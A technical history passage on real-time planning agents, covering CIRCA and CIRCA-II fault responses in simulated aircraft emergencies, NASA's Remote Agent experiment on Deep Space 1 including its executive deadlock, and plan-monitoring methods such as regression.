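Atkins and colleagues state several assumptions behind the response: no feature changes while the subsystem reads the sensors one after another, the model contains every actual transition to failure, no further errors affect the search for possible states, and the planner finishes before the failure occurs. The assumption of no further errors is hard to defend in an imminent-failure state, because reaching one often means that the model has just proved wrong, and the planner keeps using the same model.

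CIRCA's model also treats an action as successful once the agent starts it. To represent a gear lever that may not work, a designer must add an event that immediately puts the gear back up. In the symposium version, Atkins and colleagues admit that this way of modelling unreliable actions "is not elegant".

### The simulated gear failures

Atkins and colleagues tested the method on the staged F-16 gear failure, editing the model to produce different classes of state. To create a dead-end state, they included a likely event that raised the gear. To create a removed state, they made that event improbable and the gear-down command slow. To create an imminent-failure state, they left the event out.

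| Run | Gear-down command in model | Gear-up event in model | Class detected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | No | None (detection off) | Lands with gear up and crashes |
| 2 | Not applicable | Yes | None (detection off) | Flies straight ahead until it runs out of fuel and crashes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Dead-end by necessity | Flies go-arounds until it runs out of fuel and crashes |
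| 4 | No | Yes | Dead-end by necessity | Gear locks by itself during a go-around; lands safely |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Dead-end by choice | Lowers gear during a go-around; lands safely |
| 6 | Yes, but slow | Yes, but improbable | Removed | Lowers gear during a go-around; lands safely |
| 7 | Yes | No | Imminent-failure | Lowers gear during a go-around; lands safely |

The aircraft crashed in both runs without detection. In the five runs with detection, it landed safely four times and ran out of fuel once.

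Runs 1 and 7 are the most informative comparison because the model left out the gear-up event in both. The aircraft landed on its belly in the run without detection. When detection was used, the check found that the gear was up, and the planner built a new plan that used the command to lower it.

In run 5, the planner had information about both the fault and the remedy, but its first plan only held altitude. After detection, the planner had to find a path from "gear up" to the new goal. In run 6, the slow gear-down command presumably fitted into the schedule once the aircraft had left the approach, because the other tasks no longer competed for time.

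Runs 3 and 4 had the same inputs but different outcomes. The model included no way to lower the gear, and the aircraft in run 4 landed only because the gear locked by itself. Atkins and colleagues note that this had happened occasionally. The go-around gave the gear time to lock and brought the aircraft back to the runway, but the new plan did nothing to fix the fault. So only three of the four safe landings came from a new plan that dealt with the gear.

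Runs 2 and 3 also show a weakness in the definition of a dead-end state, which counts as safe because no modelled change leads from it to failure. An aircraft that holds altitude indefinitely will run out of fuel, but its state counts as safe because fuel is not among the features that Atkins and colleagues list.

The seven runs show that CIRCA can detect and respond to each class when its designers have supplied the right feature and the right transition to failure. The researchers chose the fault, gave the planner a gear sensor, and specified that landing with the gear up was fatal. They report one outcome for each run, with no false-alarm rate or timing statistics, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often the method would succeed with a fault that nobody had selected in advance.

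They also tested traffic on a collision course during the final approach and reported similar results. They describe both emergencies as relatively simple to model. They had not yet shown that CIRCA could cope with several unhandled states during one plan, or with features that affect one another. Their low-level controller was too simple to recover the aircraft from extreme attitudes, such as a very steep bank, so the tests excluded many of the emergencies that give a pilot the least time to think.

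### No limit on planning time

In these tests, Atkins and colleagues assume the aircraft is high enough and far enough from the runway for the planner to finish before touchdown. They call the reaction only "coincidentally real-time". The detection checks run on a fixed schedule, but the search for a new plan can take any length of time.

Atkins and Durfee explain in *Building a Plan with Real-Time Execution Guarantees* that CIRCA originally set no limit on the time for building a new plan, on the assumption that the running plan could keep the system safe indefinitely. That assumption does not hold in a removed or imminent-failure state, where the running plan may contain nothing to prevent the approaching failure. The planner then has a hard deadline for building a new plan.

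In *Achieving Fully-Automated Aircraft Flight with Limited Resources*, Atkins and Durfee consider an aircraft that has lost all its engines. The planner must finish while the aircraft still has enough height to reach an airport or an open field. They suggest that when time is short, the planner could first produce a rough plan that only keeps the aircraft safe, then use the time gained to work out a complete one.

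For such a plan to be useful, the planner would have to examine the most important states first, and by then it already examined states in order of probability. If it stops early, the next state in the queue is the most likely of those the plan leaves out. The probability of that one state can understate the total risk when many states remain. A thousand unexamined states with a probability of 0.01 per cent each could together amount to a 10 per cent chance of reaching a state the plan does not cover.

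Atkins and Durfee propose a broader score for each state s:

u(s) = a·p(s) + b·t(s) + c·p_f(s, n)

Here p(s) is the probability of reaching state s, t(s) is the shortest time in which the agent could reach it, and p_f(s, n) is the probability of failure within n steps of s. The planner would examine the states with the highest scores first. The constants a, b and c weight the terms, and the researchers had not yet determined their values. They wanted to give priority to states that could arise soon, which would require b to be negative. They acknowledged that even the best scoring rule could not guarantee a good plan if the planner had to finish quickly.

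The alternative was to prepare some reactions in advance. In *Avoiding Failure via Pre-planned Responses and Time-Bounded Planning*, Atkins and Durfee (1997) proposed using stored plans when failure could come quickly, and replanning only when failure was distant or the model contained no transition to it.

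## Reacting before failure with stored plans, 1997–1999

In 1997, Atkins and Durfee proposed a scheme with three levels, two of which used stored plans. If failure could come quickly, CIRCA would switch to a plan from a small, fast store inside its real-time subsystem. If failure would take somewhat longer, CIRCA would have time to fetch a plan from a larger store. At the third level, it would replan within a time limit. Atkins and Durfee were still running tests on a flight simulator when they published this outline.

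In a 1999 thesis, Atkins reduced the levels to two in CIRCA-II, a new version of the system. In a dangerous state, the system switches to a stored contingency plan. In a safe state, such as a dead-end state, it keeps running the old plan while the planner takes as long as it needs to build a new one. Atkins considered intermediate levels, such as a planner that adapts solutions to earlier problems, but for many planning methods it is hard to predict how good an answer will be or how long it will take.

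### The plan cache and the dispatcher

CIRCA-II does as much planning as it can before the danger starts. An airliner parked at its gate is safe indefinitely, so the planner can take as long as it needs there. It builds a nominal plan for each stage of the flight, and contingency plans for dangerous states that the nominal plans leave out. CIRCA-II stores all of these in a plan cache before it starts the first nominal plan.

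A program called the dispatcher manages the cache. For every stored plan, ID3 builds a decision tree that tests whether the plan covers a given state. When a detection check in the running plan succeeds, the system goes through these steps:

1. The running plan sends the dispatcher the value of every feature.
2. The dispatcher tries the contingency plans that belong to the current nominal plan, one after another, until it finds one that covers the state.
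3. It stops the old plan, starts the new one and notifies the planner.
4. If no stored plan covers the state, it sends the feature values to the planner and asks for a new plan.

At step 4 the system reverts to the 1996 method. This is harmless in a dead-end state, but in a dangerous state with no cached plan, the aircraft may crash before the system can react.

A contingency plan is meant only to prevent failure, and it may take the aircraft away from its destination. After meeting bad weather, for example, an aircraft might turn away and enter a holding pattern while the planner works out a route to another airport. The contingency plan has to last only until the new plan is ready. It also replaces the nominal plan's schedule instead of adding to it, so it can include actions that didn't fit in that schedule.

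### How soon the stored plan must start

A stored plan is useful only if it starts before failure. Suppose the agent enters an unhandled state s just after the detection check has run. Three delays follow:

- **Detection.** The agent must wait for the next check. Atkins takes this delay, t_d, to be the period of the check.
- **Retrieval.** If the current nominal plan has n contingency plans, and testing one of them takes at most t_max, the dispatcher may need n × t_max to find the right one.
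- **Start-up.** Stopping the old plan and starting the new one takes a nearly constant time, t_over.

Failure cannot come sooner than the minimum time to failure from s, written minΔ(s). The new plan is therefore sure to start in time if

minΔ(s) ≥ t_d + n × t_max + t_over

In an illustrative aircraft, the detection check runs every 200 ms, testing a stored plan takes up to 15 ms, and start-up takes 50 ms. With 12 contingency plans, reacting can take up to 200 + 180 + 50 = 430 ms. With 22 plans, it can take up to 200 + 330 + 50 = 580 ms. If some state can lead to failure after 500 ms, the smaller cache protects the aircraft in that state, but the larger one may not. The largest cache that is safe for every such state is (500 − 200 − 50) / 15, rounded down to 16 plans.

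So covering more unplanned-for states slows the guaranteed response to each. A designer could compensate by running the detection check every 100 ms, which would cut the guaranteed response time with 22 plans to 480 ms, but the check would then use twice as much processor time. Dividing the flight into shorter stages might also help, because the dispatcher searches only the contingency plans for the current stage.

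The dispatcher tries plans in the order they entered the cache, so the twelfth plan still starts within 430 ms even if ten more come after it. The planner puts plans for dangerous removed states first because the model gives those states some chance of occurring, whereas an imminent-failure state occurs only if the model is wrong. The agent is therefore slowest to respond when its model is wrong. Sorting the plans by time to failure would satisfy the condition if any order could, for the same reason that earliest-deadline-first scheduling works.

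The condition covers only the time until the new plan starts. A cautious designer would also include the time the plan takes to run its first protective action and the time the aircraft takes to respond. Adding 100 ms for that action, in line with the run times in Atkins's tests, raises the 12-plan total from 430 to 530 ms, which is too late for a failure that can come after 500 ms. Atkins reports that switching plans took an insignificant time compared with running the test-action pairs, but warns that this might not hold for an agent whose actions take only milliseconds.

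CIRCA-II guarantees a response in states that meet the condition and makes only a best-effort response in the others. Atkins expected some agents to fill their cache before covering every dangerous state. Those agents would then need a planner that could itself meet deadlines, which she left to future work.

To use the condition, designers must know which features reveal the state, which changes lead quickly from it to failure, and the shortest time each change can take. Atkins also assumes that the agent can observe every feature and that its actions work safely when their preconditions hold. In an imminent-failure state, the estimate of the time left before failure comes from a model that has just proved wrong.

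### Ignoring states and tolerating failure

If the original CIRCA's planner could not guarantee safety in every reachable state, scheduling failed and there was no plan, as Atkins and Durfee acknowledged in 1996. CIRCA-II has two thresholds that let the planner accept some risk instead.

The planner ignores any state that the agent's probability of visiting during the plan puts below the removal threshold, P_removed. For the states that the plan covers, the agent's chance of failing on each visit must stay below the tolerance threshold, P_thresh. Raising P_removed can remove actions from the schedule, while raising P_thresh keeps the actions but gives them later deadlines, so the agent can check less often whether they are needed.

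A simulated flight that needed five protective actions illustrates the removal threshold:

| Action | Longest run time | Must repeat within | Highest probability of a state that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 2,150 | 45,000 | 1.0 |
| Avoid traffic | 2,150 | 20,000 | 0.943 |
| Correct course | 5,325 | 90,000 | 0.9 |
| Resume heading | 2,150 | 45,000 | 0.89 |
| Avoid tornado | 4,150 | 9,000 | 0.057 |

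Together the actions need about 72 per cent of the processor, so they pass a simple utilisation check. But this scheduler cannot interrupt an action once it has begun. Correcting the course and avoiding a tornado take a total of 9,475 units of simulation time, and the tornado action must repeat within 9,000. The scheduler searches for the largest set of actions that will fit, finds that it can keep the four other than tornado avoidance, and recommends a removal threshold of 0.057. The planner then ignores the tornado states, and the next attempt at scheduling succeeds.

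CIRCA-II raises this threshold automatically, and Atkins set no upper limit on it. The planner can therefore always produce a schedulable plan eventually by ignoring enough states. She suggested that a later version should decide when the ignored states are reason enough not to take off.

The designer sets the tolerance threshold before planning starts, and the default is zero. Atkins's example is an aircraft flying at high altitude towards its next waypoint. In each time step it has a 5 per cent chance of dropping to low altitude. It cannot reach the waypoint in the first five steps, and its chance of doing so rises in each of the next five. Together, these probabilities give a 0.33 probability that the aircraft drops to low altitude before it arrives.

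At low altitude the aircraft cannot hit the ground during the first five steps, but after that it may. The plan includes a climb back to high altitude, and the planner must decide how long the climb may take. The table below gives her figures for the risk after each descent. The last column gives the risk for the whole leg, calculated from her figures, assuming the aircraft has the same 0.33 chance of losing height again after every climb.

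| Time steps allowed for the climb | Crash probability after each descent | Crash probability before the waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.187 | 0.084 |

Here q is the risk after each descent and f is the risk for the whole leg. The aircraft either crashes on its first descent or climbs and faces the same risk again, so f = 0.33q + 0.33(1 − q)f, which gives f = 0.33q / (1 − 0.33(1 − q)).

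With a tolerance of 0.05, the planner can allow the climb seven steps. Raising the tolerance to 0.2 allows ten steps, which halves the processor time the action needs. The tolerance applies to each visit to each dangerous state, so even at 0.05, the total risk over a long flight with many such visits could be far higher than 5 per cent.

The tolerance also affects the condition for the plan cache. CIRCA-II defines the minimum time to failure as the first time step when the accumulated chance of failure reaches the tolerance. If nothing stops the aircraft in this example, its chance of having crashed is 0.05 at step 5 and 0.145 at step 6. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore moves the minimum from step 5 to step 6. The stored plan appears to have one more time step in which to start, although the aircraft may already have crashed.

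Both thresholds depend on the designer's event probabilities. Atkins used simple made-up values in her flight examples because collecting real statistics was beyond the scope of the thesis. In general, CIRCA-II has no way to combine its approximate state probabilities into a probability that the whole plan will succeed.

She drew several curves of how she expected success to change as processor capacity falls. She calls them qualitative, and they don't show measured results. In them, the original CIRCA's success rate stays at 100% until the plan no longer fits, then drops to zero. CIRCA-II's success rate declines gradually, and the plan cache delays the decline.

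### Plans for a failed processor

Stored plans can also prepare the system for faults in the computer that runs the plan. The designer lists the hardware faults that the system must survive. For each one, the scheduler checks whether the current plan would fit on the hardware that still works. If not, the planner builds a smaller plan and stores it for use after that fault.

To choose which task to drop, a program between the planner and the scheduler tries removing each one in turn. Each time, it divides the value of the remaining tasks by the load on the busiest resource. It then recommends dropping the task whose removal gives the highest result.

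Atkins's example is an aircraft with two processors and one communication channel. The aircraft's nominal plan has two tasks, which she values equally, and the reduced plan replaces both.

| Plan | Task | Share of two processors | Share of one processor | Share of channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Avoid collisions | 58% | 117% | 33% |
| Nominal | Keep to the trajectory | 33% | 67% | 0% |
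| Reduced | Declare an emergency | n/a | 17% | 17% |
| Reduced | Follow headings from air traffic control | n/a | 50% | 42% |

The nominal plan uses 92 per cent of two processors but would need 183 per cent of one. Dropping collision avoidance reduces the load on the remaining processor to 67 per cent and yields 1.5 units of value per unit of load. Dropping the trajectory task instead still leaves the load at 117 per cent, with a ratio of only 0.86. The program therefore recommends dropping collision avoidance.

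A damaged aircraft following the reduced plan can stop looking for other traffic because air traffic control takes over that work. Once the aircraft declares an emergency, controllers clear the airspace around it and tell it which headings to fly. The guarantee then depends on a working communication channel and on controllers responding in time, neither of which the planner can ensure.

Atkins worked this example out on paper. CIRCA-II could not yet run a plan on several processors, and it had no monitors to detect that one had failed. If the dispatcher ran on the processor that failed, nothing could switch to the reduced plan, so she proposed spreading the dispatcher over several processors. The low-level flight controller needed separate fault-tolerant hardware. Even a finished version would cover only the faults the designer had listed.

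### Running tasks at lower quality

An overloaded agent can often run a task less frequently or in a simpler form instead of dropping it. Atkins and Tarek Abdelzaher, a fellow graduate student, studied how a scheduler could make this choice through quality-of-service negotiation.

The designer lists several acceptable quality levels for each task, with a reward for each level and a penalty for rejecting the task. The scheduler starts with every task at its best level. If they don't all fit, it lowers the task that would lose the least reward by dropping one level, then tries again. This is quick to compute, but because it considers only one step at a time, it may miss the best combination.

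They tested the idea on the simulated F-16 using RTPOOL, a scheduling service from the University of Michigan's real-time group. It was not yet part of CIRCA-II. The results were measurements of simulated flight, unlike the curves of expected success.

The control task, which calculates commands for the aircraft's controls, ran at different intervals during a take-off, climb and 90-degree turn. When the task ran every 0.2 seconds, the aircraft flew well. With a run every second, it remained stable but held a steep pitch angle for longer, responded more slowly in roll and overshot noticeably. With a run every five seconds, it became unstable. A simpler version of the task, which left out secondary controls such as afterburners, shortened each run from 80 to 60 ms and made the climb only slightly worse.

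In another test, the aircraft also had a task that scanned the radar for enemy targets and fired missiles at them. At full quality, the four flight tasks needed 90 per cent of one processor and the missile task needed 50 per cent of another. All five tasks ran at full quality until one processor failed. They then had to share the remaining processor, and would have needed 140 per cent of its capacity to keep running at full quality.

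The outcome depended on the reward for keeping the missile task at its higher level. With a reward of 30, the scheduler lowered the missile task and two of the less urgent flight tasks. The aircraft flew a little sluggishly but remained stable, and it could no longer fire at most targets. With a reward of 200, the scheduler kept the missile task at its higher level and reduced every flight task to its lowest level. The aircraft kept attacking targets until it went out of control and crashed.

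The second outcome was deliberate, because the high reward represented an expendable drone. Atkins says that designers should never list an unstable level as acceptable, and that she included the five-second control task for comparison. The test still shows a limit of any scheduling guarantee, since the control task could meet every five-second deadline and the aircraft would still crash because five seconds was too long. Someone has to know which intervals keep the aircraft stable before the scheduler can choose safely among them.

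### Simulated emergencies

Atkins returned to the landing-gear failure to test CIRCA-II's stored plans. Her flight model could describe 50,176 states, but the planner needed to generate only about 200 for a circuit of the airfield. As in the 1996 test of removed states, she made some actions so slow that the planner had to drop the gear-up states from the approach plan. This time the planner also stored a go-around as a contingency plan.

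When the gear retracted on the approach, the check detected it and the dispatcher started the go-around. Unlike in 1996, the planner didn't have to work out what to do next until the go-around had started. Atkins also deleted the gear-raising event from the model and repeated the test. The imminent-failure check detected the fault instead, and the aircraft flew the same go-around.

The stored plan gained time but did not repair the gear. This version of the model had no action for operating the gear mechanism, so, as in two of the 1996 runs, the aircraft would either land after the gear came down by itself or fly go-arounds until it ran out of fuel. By luck, according to Atkins, the go-around brought the aircraft back to exactly the state it had reached on its first circuit, so it could reuse the remaining nominal plans.

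The checks also left gaps. To save processor time, no plan checked the gear during climb and cruise, when a gear-up aircraft is in no immediate danger and can still reach its next waypoint. The approach plan would then detect the fault, unless the gear failed at touchdown. Her account of these flights describes what the aircraft did but gives no response times, so it does not test the time-to-failure condition near its limit.

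A later demonstration, with researchers at the Honeywell Technology Center, used an unmanned combat aircraft in the same simulator. Radar-guided missiles attacked it at high altitude and infrared missiles at low altitude. Atkins designed the problem so that no single plan could fit the actions for evading both. She compared three ways of dealing with this:

| Method | Threat that the nominal plan ignores | Probability of meeting that threat | Success |
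|---|---|---|---|
| A person deletes one threat from the model | Radar missiles | 0.80 | 20% |
| The planner removes improbable states | Infrared missiles | 0.24 | 76% |
| The planner also stores a contingency plan | Infrared missiles | 0.24 | 100% |

In the first case, the person deletes the radar missiles because they have the lower rate of attack in each time step. This is a mistake because the aircraft spends most of the mission at high altitude, the only place where that rate applies. CIRCA-II also calculates how likely the aircraft is to be at each altitude, and finds that the infrared missiles are the safer threat to ignore. The third method uses the same nominal plan as the second, but adds a check for infrared missiles and a stored plan for evading them. Once the threat has passed, the dispatcher switches back to the nominal plan.

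The simulated aircraft behaved as expected in each case: it evaded the missiles that its plans covered and was destroyed by those they did not. Atkins calculated the percentages from the model's state probabilities, not from counts of flights, and assumed that an ignored missile always destroys the aircraft. The 100 per cent figure also depends on the switch always being in time and every evasion working. The comparison shows well why state probabilities are more useful than event rates for deciding what to ignore, but it is much weaker evidence of how often CIRCA-II would succeed in an environment that its designer had not built.

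Atkins acknowledged that much testing remained. She had begun to compare CIRCA-II's calculated probabilities with the results of random simulations, and planned to count how often a running agent entered the states its plan had removed. She also wanted to compare CIRCA-II with other systems, but saw no obviously fair way to do so. A state that is unplanned-for in one system may be planned-for in another, depending on how each designer writes the model. The results would also depend on the deadlines chosen, with tight ones favouring CIRCA-II and loose ones favouring the other systems.

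### The model aircraft

A real aircraft would have faced emergencies that the researchers did not control. The University of Michigan had built a radio-controlled aircraft with an eleven-foot wingspan, weighing just under 55 pounds, and Atkins had hoped to include its flights in her thesis. Electrical noise and power failures delayed the work. By 1999 the team was still calibrating the sensors and had not yet tested a basic flight controller, so CIRCA-II had not flown the aircraft.

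She described the plans she hoped CIRCA-II would generate for two emergencies, engine failure and ice on the airframe. The nominal plan would check for both while the aircraft flew around the field. If the engine failed, a stored plan would prevent a stall by setting the best gliding speed. Below a minimum height, the aircraft would land straight ahead, because turning back could itself cause a stall. Above that height, it would glide towards the field. These actions had to meet deadlines, but restarting the engine and sending an emergency code could wait until there was spare time.

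The icing plan would turn the aircraft around if it had just entered cloud. If the aircraft was near the top of the cloud and could still climb, it would climb out. If ice prevented a climb and there was enough height above the ground, the aircraft would descend to melt the ice. A separate program would have to detect the fault before the dispatcher could look for a plan. It would compare the aircraft's behaviour with a model of its dynamics and report "icing" or "engine failure" to CIRCA-II as a feature.

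A human pilot with a radio transmitter could override the computers throughout these flights. Atkins also had not yet worked out how to write the model so that the planner would produce the lower-priority actions, such as restarting the engine, on its own.

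## Diagnosis and monitoring of plans in execution, 1998–2010

CIRCA-II could respond to icing or engine failure only after a separate program reported the fault. In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, a system that inferred faults itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the system controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent a few goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the commands on board.

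### Inferring a fault from a model

Remote Agent's planner starts from the spacecraft's current state and its goals, then adds tasks until the plan meets every constraint in its model. For example, the engine needs 2,416 watts, and the spacecraft must point in one direction while the engine runs. If a choice can't lead to a valid plan, the planner returns to the most recent choice and tries another option. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on Deep Space 1's 20 MHz processor.

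A second program, the executive, breaks each task into commands and sends them. It also monitors the conditions each running task depends on. If the camera switches off while the spacecraft is taking pictures, the executive interrupts the task and tries to turn the camera back on. The plan gives a range of times for each task, which usually leaves some time for such repairs.

The third program, Livingstone, infers which component has failed and looks for a way to work around the fault. In *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, Williams (1996) presents it as a reactive system that still makes significant deductions between sensing and responding. PRS had avoided such deductions by looking up procedures that people had written in advance.

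Livingstone's model lists the possible modes of each component. A switch, for instance, may be on, off or stuck in either position. Each mode has a simple description of how the component behaves in it, such as "no flow" for a closed valve. Other software converts the sensor readings into equally coarse values, such as "zero" or "non-zero" current. Livingstone then works as follows:

1. It observes each command from the executive and predicts what the sensors should show next.
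2. If the readings contradict the prediction, it searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits them.
3. When the executive asks for a repair, it searches the same model for the cheapest commands that would restore the conditions the task needs.
4. It gives the executive one command at a time and checks the result of each.

Suppose the executive has just commanded the camera off. One sensor reports the position of the camera's switch and another measures the current through it. In this illustrative case, the readings point to different faults:

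| Switch sensor | Current | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Zero | Everything works |
| On | Non-zero | The switch is still on |
| On | Zero | The switch sensor has failed |
| Off | Non-zero | The current sensor has failed |

If each component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, a single failure with that probability can explain the readings in the third row. A stuck switch could also produce them, but only if the current sensor had failed too, and the chance of both is 1 in a million.

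The diagnosis needs to be only precise enough to choose a repair. Livingstone might infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, but not which one. That would be enough, because the same change of control mode would deal with either fault.

Most components also have an "unknown" mode, which is consistent with any behaviour. Livingstone can therefore infer that a component has failed in a way nobody foresaw, whereas CIRCA's checks could detect only states that the planner had listed. But the failure still has to produce readings that contradict the other modes in the model, and the "unknown" label doesn't indicate how to repair it. The Deep Space 1 team also chose to model the power buses as always working, because it considered their failure too unlikely and too fatal to include in the diagnosis.

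Livingstone's search will find an explanation if the model contains one, but it is not guaranteed to do so within a fixed time. The model had 12 switches with seven modes each, which alone allow 7¹², or about 13.8 billion, combinations. Livingstone tries the most likely combinations first and uses each contradiction it finds to rule out others. This usually makes a single fault quick to find, but in the worst case the search can still grow exponentially with the number of components.

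A repair can also disrupt other tasks. On Deep Space 1, one electronics board controlled both the mechanism that pointed the engine and the one that turned the solar panels. Resetting the board to fix the engine's mechanism would also interrupt control of the panels. The executive therefore had to pass Livingstone the conditions that every running task needed, not just those of the task that had failed.

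If every repair fails, the executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and asks the planner for a new plan. If a problem is too serious, the last resort is to wait for help from Earth, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

All of this depends on having a safe state to wait in. A spacecraft cruising between planets can spend 90 minutes in standby, but one descending to a surface cannot. Even in cruise, Deep Space 1 had separate, conventional fault protection in case Remote Agent reacted too slowly. The team set Remote Agent to respond at a slightly lower threshold so that it would normally act first. If Remote Agent took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault.

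### Four planned faults and a deadlock

The team could not count on anything breaking during the experiment, so they simulated faults by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) lists four:

| Date | Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that left the camera on |
| 21 May | Electronics unit failed | Reset the unit |
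| 21 May | Sensor failed | Identified the sensor, not the device it monitored, as the fault |
| 21 May | Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

Only the camera fault required a new plan. Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then had to replan because a camera that stays on uses power that other tasks might need.

These tests show that the three programs could work together on a real spacecraft. They are weaker evidence of how the programs would handle unforeseen faults, because the engineers had chosen all four simulated faults from those in the model and rehearsed them on the ground. The hardware was working normally, so the tests could not show whether the repairs would have fixed a real fault.

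The more informative fault was accidental. At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy and the rest of Remote Agent was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then ended the run, which had met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives.

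Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the cause. Two concurrent tasks in the executive took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other. To avoid missing a signal while it was busy, a task compared a counter of past signals with the value it had last recorded. If the counter had changed, the task carried on, and if not, it went to sleep until the next signal. The failure took three steps:

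1. The first task checked the counter, found no change and was about to go to sleep.
2. Before it did so, the other task sent a signal, which raised the counter.
3. The first task went to sleep anyway, because it had already made the check. The other task then waited for a reply that never came.

This is a deadlock. The code needed a critical section, which would have prevented other tasks from running between the check and the sleep.

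The interval was so short that testing had never exposed the error. JPL cites about 3,000 runs on Earth without it, and Havelund and colleagues report over 300 hours of system testing on JPL's flight testbed. Two years earlier, the same group had checked a simplified model of the code with SPIN, a model checker that automatically examines every order in which concurrent tasks can interleave. They found five errors, including an identical one in another part of the executive. After that study ended, programmers wrote the code that failed in flight, and nobody ran the same check on it.

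After the failure, the group tested how quickly they could find the error without being told where it was. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code on the Friday and Saturday, and another demonstrated the deadlock on the Sunday. Some of them recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search. Model checking of this kind would have been practical before launch, at least for small sections of code, but somebody would have had to choose the right section.

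In CIRCA's terms, the deadlock was an unmodelled state of the agent itself. Livingstone's model covered switches, valves and sensors but had no component for a blocked executive. According to JPL's release, Remote Agent provided "all the clues" to the error, but people detected and diagnosed it. They had time to do so because a late engine shutdown did not harm the spacecraft.

The engineers wrote a correction within a day, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because there was too little time to test it and the error was unlikely to recur in a short run. Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario on 21 May and met the remaining objectives.

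Another unexpected problem occurred in that run when a message about the engine's state was lost on its way to Remote Agent as the engine was starting. Livingstone relied on such messages to infer the engine's state, so Remote Agent's estimate differed from the real state. The difference was harmless. Bernard and colleagues note that repeating the messages periodically would have avoided the problem, but they had judged this to be outside the experiment's scope.

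*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team discovered early in 1999 that the planner could work correctly and still fail to find a plan within its time limit. Their tests had assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. They had also compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack that made planning easy. They redesigned the scenario to avoid the hardest problems, then ran 88 tests in which replanning began at different times. From the results, they calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, and they prepared procedures for the ground team in case it did.

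### Which surprises matter

Livingstone diagnoses what has gone wrong. In 2005, Fritz found that researchers had largely neglected the separate question of whether the plan needs to change. In the artificial problems used to test planners, nearly every difference between prediction and observation matters, because designers include only the features that the problem needs. In the real world, measurements rarely match predictions exactly, and most unexpected events are irrelevant to the plan. Designers can't leave such events out of the model, because some matter in certain situations.

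Surprises are unavoidable because nobody can list every condition required for an action to work. John McCarthy described this in 1977 as the qualification problem. An agent that replanned after every surprise would rarely get anything done, particularly if each new plan took an hour.

Some planners recorded enough about a plan to avoid this. SIPE, from the 1980s, labelled the effects of each action with the point up to which they had to last, so losing an effect after that point didn't matter. A method that De Giacomo and colleagues published in 1998 instead simulates the rest of the plan from the new state, and ignores the surprise if the simulation succeeds. If it fails, the method looks for the shortest sequence of actions that would make the plan work again. Fritz points out that this treats every relevant surprise as harmful. If somebody has already done half the agent's work, the simulation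 may succeed and the agent will carry on with a plan that is now longer than necessary.

*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) deals with changes that occur during planning. As the planner makes each choice, it sets up monitors for the facts behind that choice, including those that led it to reject the alternatives. Suppose a spacecraft's planner chooses to photograph asteroid A because asteroid B is out of view. A monitor would then report if B came into view, even though the plan to photograph A might still work. For a planner that takes 50 to 90 minutes, this could prevent a plan from being out of date by the time it is finished.

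Rationale-based monitors can detect only changes in the facts that the planner considered. Each check can be short, but the number of monitors grows with the number of choices. The method also sets no limit on how long the planner takes to revise its choices after a monitor reports a change.

### Working backwards from the goal

Regression gives an exact test of whether a surprise affects the rest of a plan. Shakey's triangle tables stored the results of regression for simple plans, and Fritz argues that the same approach extends to richer descriptions of actions.

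Take an illustrative spacecraft whose goal is to have a picture of an asteroid in its memory. Its plan has two actions:

1. Turn to the asteroid. The thrusters must be working. Afterwards, the spacecraft is pointing at the asteroid.
2. Take the picture. The spacecraft must be pointing at the asteroid, the camera must be on and there must be free memory. Afterwards, the picture is in memory.

Regression starts with the goal, "picture in memory". Action 2 achieves this, so the agent replaces it with the conditions action 2 needs: "pointing at the asteroid", "camera on" and "memory free". Action 1 achieves the first of these, so the agent replaces it with the condition action 1 needs, "thrusters working". The other two conditions remain because action 1 does not affect them.

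| Point in the plan | What must be true for the rest to succeed |
|---|---|
| Before the turn | Thrusters working, camera on, free memory |
| Before the picture | Pointing at the asteroid, camera on, free memory |
| At the end | Picture in memory |

The agent can ignore a radio failure before the turn because no condition involves the radio. A thruster failure matters before the turn, but not afterward as long as the spacecraft stays pointed at the asteroid. A camera failure matters until the picture is in memory.

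The planner can work out these conditions in advance, so the agent has only a few facts to check at each step. If each sensor has a known worst-case reading time, the check also has a known worst-case time, and a designer could schedule the check like one of CIRCA's test-action pairs. Conditional effects can make the conditions longer, but their length is known before the plan starts.

Like PLANEX, the regression test misses any danger that leaves the plan's conditions true. If the thrusters break after the turn, the spacecraft may be unable to point its antenna back towards Earth, but the test doesn't detect this because the goal was to store the picture, not to send it home. An agent with hard deadlines therefore also needs a safety check, such as CIRCA's check for imminent-failure states, or a goal that includes everything the agent must keep safe.

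A plan can also remain valid but stop being the best one. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, extended regression to detect this. Their planner records the alternatives it had not finished exploring when it chose the plan, with the conditions and cost of each. After an unexpected change, the agent recalculates only the records that the change affects.

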